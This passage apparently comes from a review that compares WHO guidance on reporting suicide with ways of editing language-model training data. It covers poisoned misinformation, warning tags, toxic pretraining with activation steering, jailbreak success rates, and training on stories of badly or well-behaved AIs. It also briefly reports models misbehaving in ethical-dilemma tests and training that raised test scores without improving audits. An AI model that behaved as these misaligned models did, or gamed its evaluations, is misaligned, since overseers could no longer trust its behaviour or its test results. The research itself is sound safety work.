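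The tag that Maini and colleagues inserted into unsafe passages seems to have worked better. Adding it to the other steps reduced attack success from 20.0% to about 8%. However, they also used the tag when the model generated answers, discarding continuations that were likely to lead to it, so the improvement does not show that the warning by itself taught the model anything. When they introduced the tag only in fine-tuning, attack success was about 30%.

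### Changing one phrase or one number

The experiment that comes closest to comparing two framings is about bushfires. During the Australian fires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. For *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) wrote training passages that varied the number and the legal wording separately.

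| Wording of the passages | Number given | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 183 | 0 of 12 |
| Arrests for arson | 24 | 7 of 12 |
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 8 of 12 |

The wording alone determined whether the model produced the false story. Many models trained on passages with the wrong number learned the number but not the story. Each row combines only three training runs, but the difference between wordings appeared in every run.

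This comparison is better controlled than any study of suicide reports and deaths. Its weakness as a test of framing is that "arrests for arson" and "charges over alleged deliberate fires" make different factual claims, not just different judgements about the same fact. It also measured what the model said, whereas a comparison of the two reports about the footballer would test how different interpretations of his death ultimately affect what readers do.

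Tian and Rizoiu also came close to comparing deletion with rewriting. They trained models on the original posts, corrected versions of them or unrelated text. The models claimed that people had been arrested for arson in 15 of 36 answers after training on the original posts, three after training on the corrected ones and one after training on the unrelated text. On this measure, rewriting the posts worked about as well as leaving them out.

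The researchers asked how many people the police had charged and tested whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100. The result was wrong in 86 of 96 cases after training on the original posts, 68 after unrelated text and 48 after the corrected posts. Rewriting the posts therefore worked better than deleting them, but none of the final models gave the correct number.

Correcting a model after it has learned something false may be harder. In another experiment, models trained first on false capital cities and then on the true ones preferred the right capital at least 96% of the time when asked directly. But in a game that used a model's yes-or-no answers to pick the capital from eight cards, they were right only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never seen the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same extra training. The corrected models seldom picked the false capital,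 so the falsehood itself had mostly gone, but their yes-or-no answers were nearly useless for identifying the true one.

The damage was much smaller when the false statements appeared alongside true ones than when they replaced them. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about tests that only ask a model direct questions. Trials of suicide stories that rely on questionnaires have a similar weakness.

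### Adding good examples

Developers can also add stories of good behaviour to the training text, much as an editor can print a story of recovery. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI systems that models were pretrained on. Models behaved worse after training on more text about badly behaved AIs and better after training on more about well-behaved ones. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

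*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compares several kinds of training on older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

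These results, together with the gains from refusals and moral education, suggest that good examples and explanations can change a model's behaviour beyond the situations they describe. But all of this evidence comes from adding or selecting material, so it doesn't show that rewording a harmful text makes it harmless.

### When harmful text is useful

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, challenge the idea that harmful text must be deleted or rewritten. They trained models with about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25%, and they trained two models on each mixture.

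Without further treatment, training on more 4chan text generally made the models more toxic. In one test, average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 was 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text and 49.5 for the model trained on 10% 4chan text. The order reversed when the researchers steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from a pattern linked to toxicity as they wrote. With weak steering, toxicity was 36.3 for the clean model and 16.3 for the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Shares above 10% helped less.

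Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. Their tests of the models' internal activity support this. But the benefit was large only with steering. It was moderate with a common method that trains a model on preferred answers, and small with ordinary fine-tuning (39.3 without 4chan text and 37.6 with 10%).

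They also write that toxic pretraining may protect models against deliberate attacks. With strong steering, attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts for the clean model and 38.5% for the model pretrained on toxic text. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13, from a simple calculation that treats the two sets of results as independent). Without steering, there was practically no difference.

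In the same study, the researchers labelled each training text as toxic or non-toxic in a sentence placed before it, then asked the finished model to continue a post labelled non-toxic. Toxicity fell to 19.0 in the first test but hardly changed in a second. Labels seem to be more useful for steering a model after training than for teaching it during training, which may explain why Maini and colleagues had more success with their tag than Slocum and colleagues had with their notices.

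Li's results are a good argument against deleting everything unpleasant, but a weaker one against rewriting, because nobody has compared the original 4chan text with a rewritten version. Rewriting might remove the features from which a model learns to recognise abuse, or the model might learn the same distinction more safely from the rewritten text. Leaving the text unchanged also carries a practical risk, because anyone who can run the model without steering gets the more toxic version.

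### Guideline edits and data edits compared

The four kinds of change in WHO's guidelines all have counterparts in training text.

| Change to a news report | Matching edit to training text | Evidence from readers | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave details out | Delete dangerous instructions | Moderate for the suicide method, thin for other details | A new context does not remove a skill the examples teach |
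| Reduce prominence | Use fewer copies or a smaller share | The most consistent link with suicides, but observational | More toxic text usually means more toxic output, but steering worked best with about 10% |
| Change the wording or explanation | Reword the same facts | An effect on attitudes, none clearly shown on deaths | One phrase changed the story that models told |
| Add or substitute material | Add warnings, refusals or good examples | A small, brief effect of recovery stories | Notices of falsehood mostly fail; refusals and good examples help |

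The two kinds of evidence agree most about method information. Readers can still learn a method from a disapproving report, and a model trained with a suitable instruction can still write insecure code. Developers who want a model to lack a dangerous skill therefore need to remove the how-to details from its training text, whatever else they change. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reported that filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data makes the safeguards of openly released models harder to undo.

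They also agree that a warning may do little if the alarming content stays. The Austrian researchers used this to explain the rise in suicides after articles that quoted experts. Their explanation is doubtful, but experiments by Slocum and colleagues support a similar one for models. WHO's advice to state the fact and leave out the myth also seems better supported for models than for people. A developer who follows it would replace a false claim with the correct one instead of keeping the false claim and adding a warning.

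The evidence on reducing exposure is conflicting. Suicides on the Vienna subway fell when newspapers almost stopped reporting them, whereas strict filtering of training text made language models more likely to help with harmful requests. This is probably because someone who never hears about a subway death does not have to respond to it, while people will ask a model about suicide whether or not its training text covered the subject, and a model with no information about suicide would be a poor source of help.

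The explanations also conflict. WHO warns against presenting suicide as normal, whereas inoculation prompting makes bad behaviour seem expected, and the behaviour then spreads less. Either side could be wrong, because the human evidence for WHO's warning is weak and Tan's explanation is still a hypothesis. But condemning harm in every sentence may not be the safest way to rewrite a text.

Nobody seems to have tested how much rewritten text is too much. WHO warns that even educational reports can do harm if they flood a community. In a possible parallel, Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on many documents about one claim sometimes mentioned it when answering only distantly related questions, and that mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced this. A hundred billion tokens of careful text about harm could also make a model raise the subject too often.

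The most important missing experiment is a comparison like the one between reports A and D. Researchers could train otherwise identical models on different versions of the same harmful pages: the originals, the originals with a warning, copies with only the dangerous details removed, and copies that keep every detail but present the harm differently. Another model would be trained on unrelated text of the same length. The tests would have to measure how each model responds to a person in distress as well as whether it refuses harmful requests.

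Researchers can use human studies to decide what to include in such an experiment, but not to predict the result. The known effects of suicide stories on people are mostly short-lived and seem to be concentrated in vulnerable readers, and a model has no obvious equivalent of either. Developers also train a model to reproduce its text word by word, including any words that come with a warning to reject them, whereas a newspaper reader doesn't have to reproduce an article and can disagree with it or forget it.
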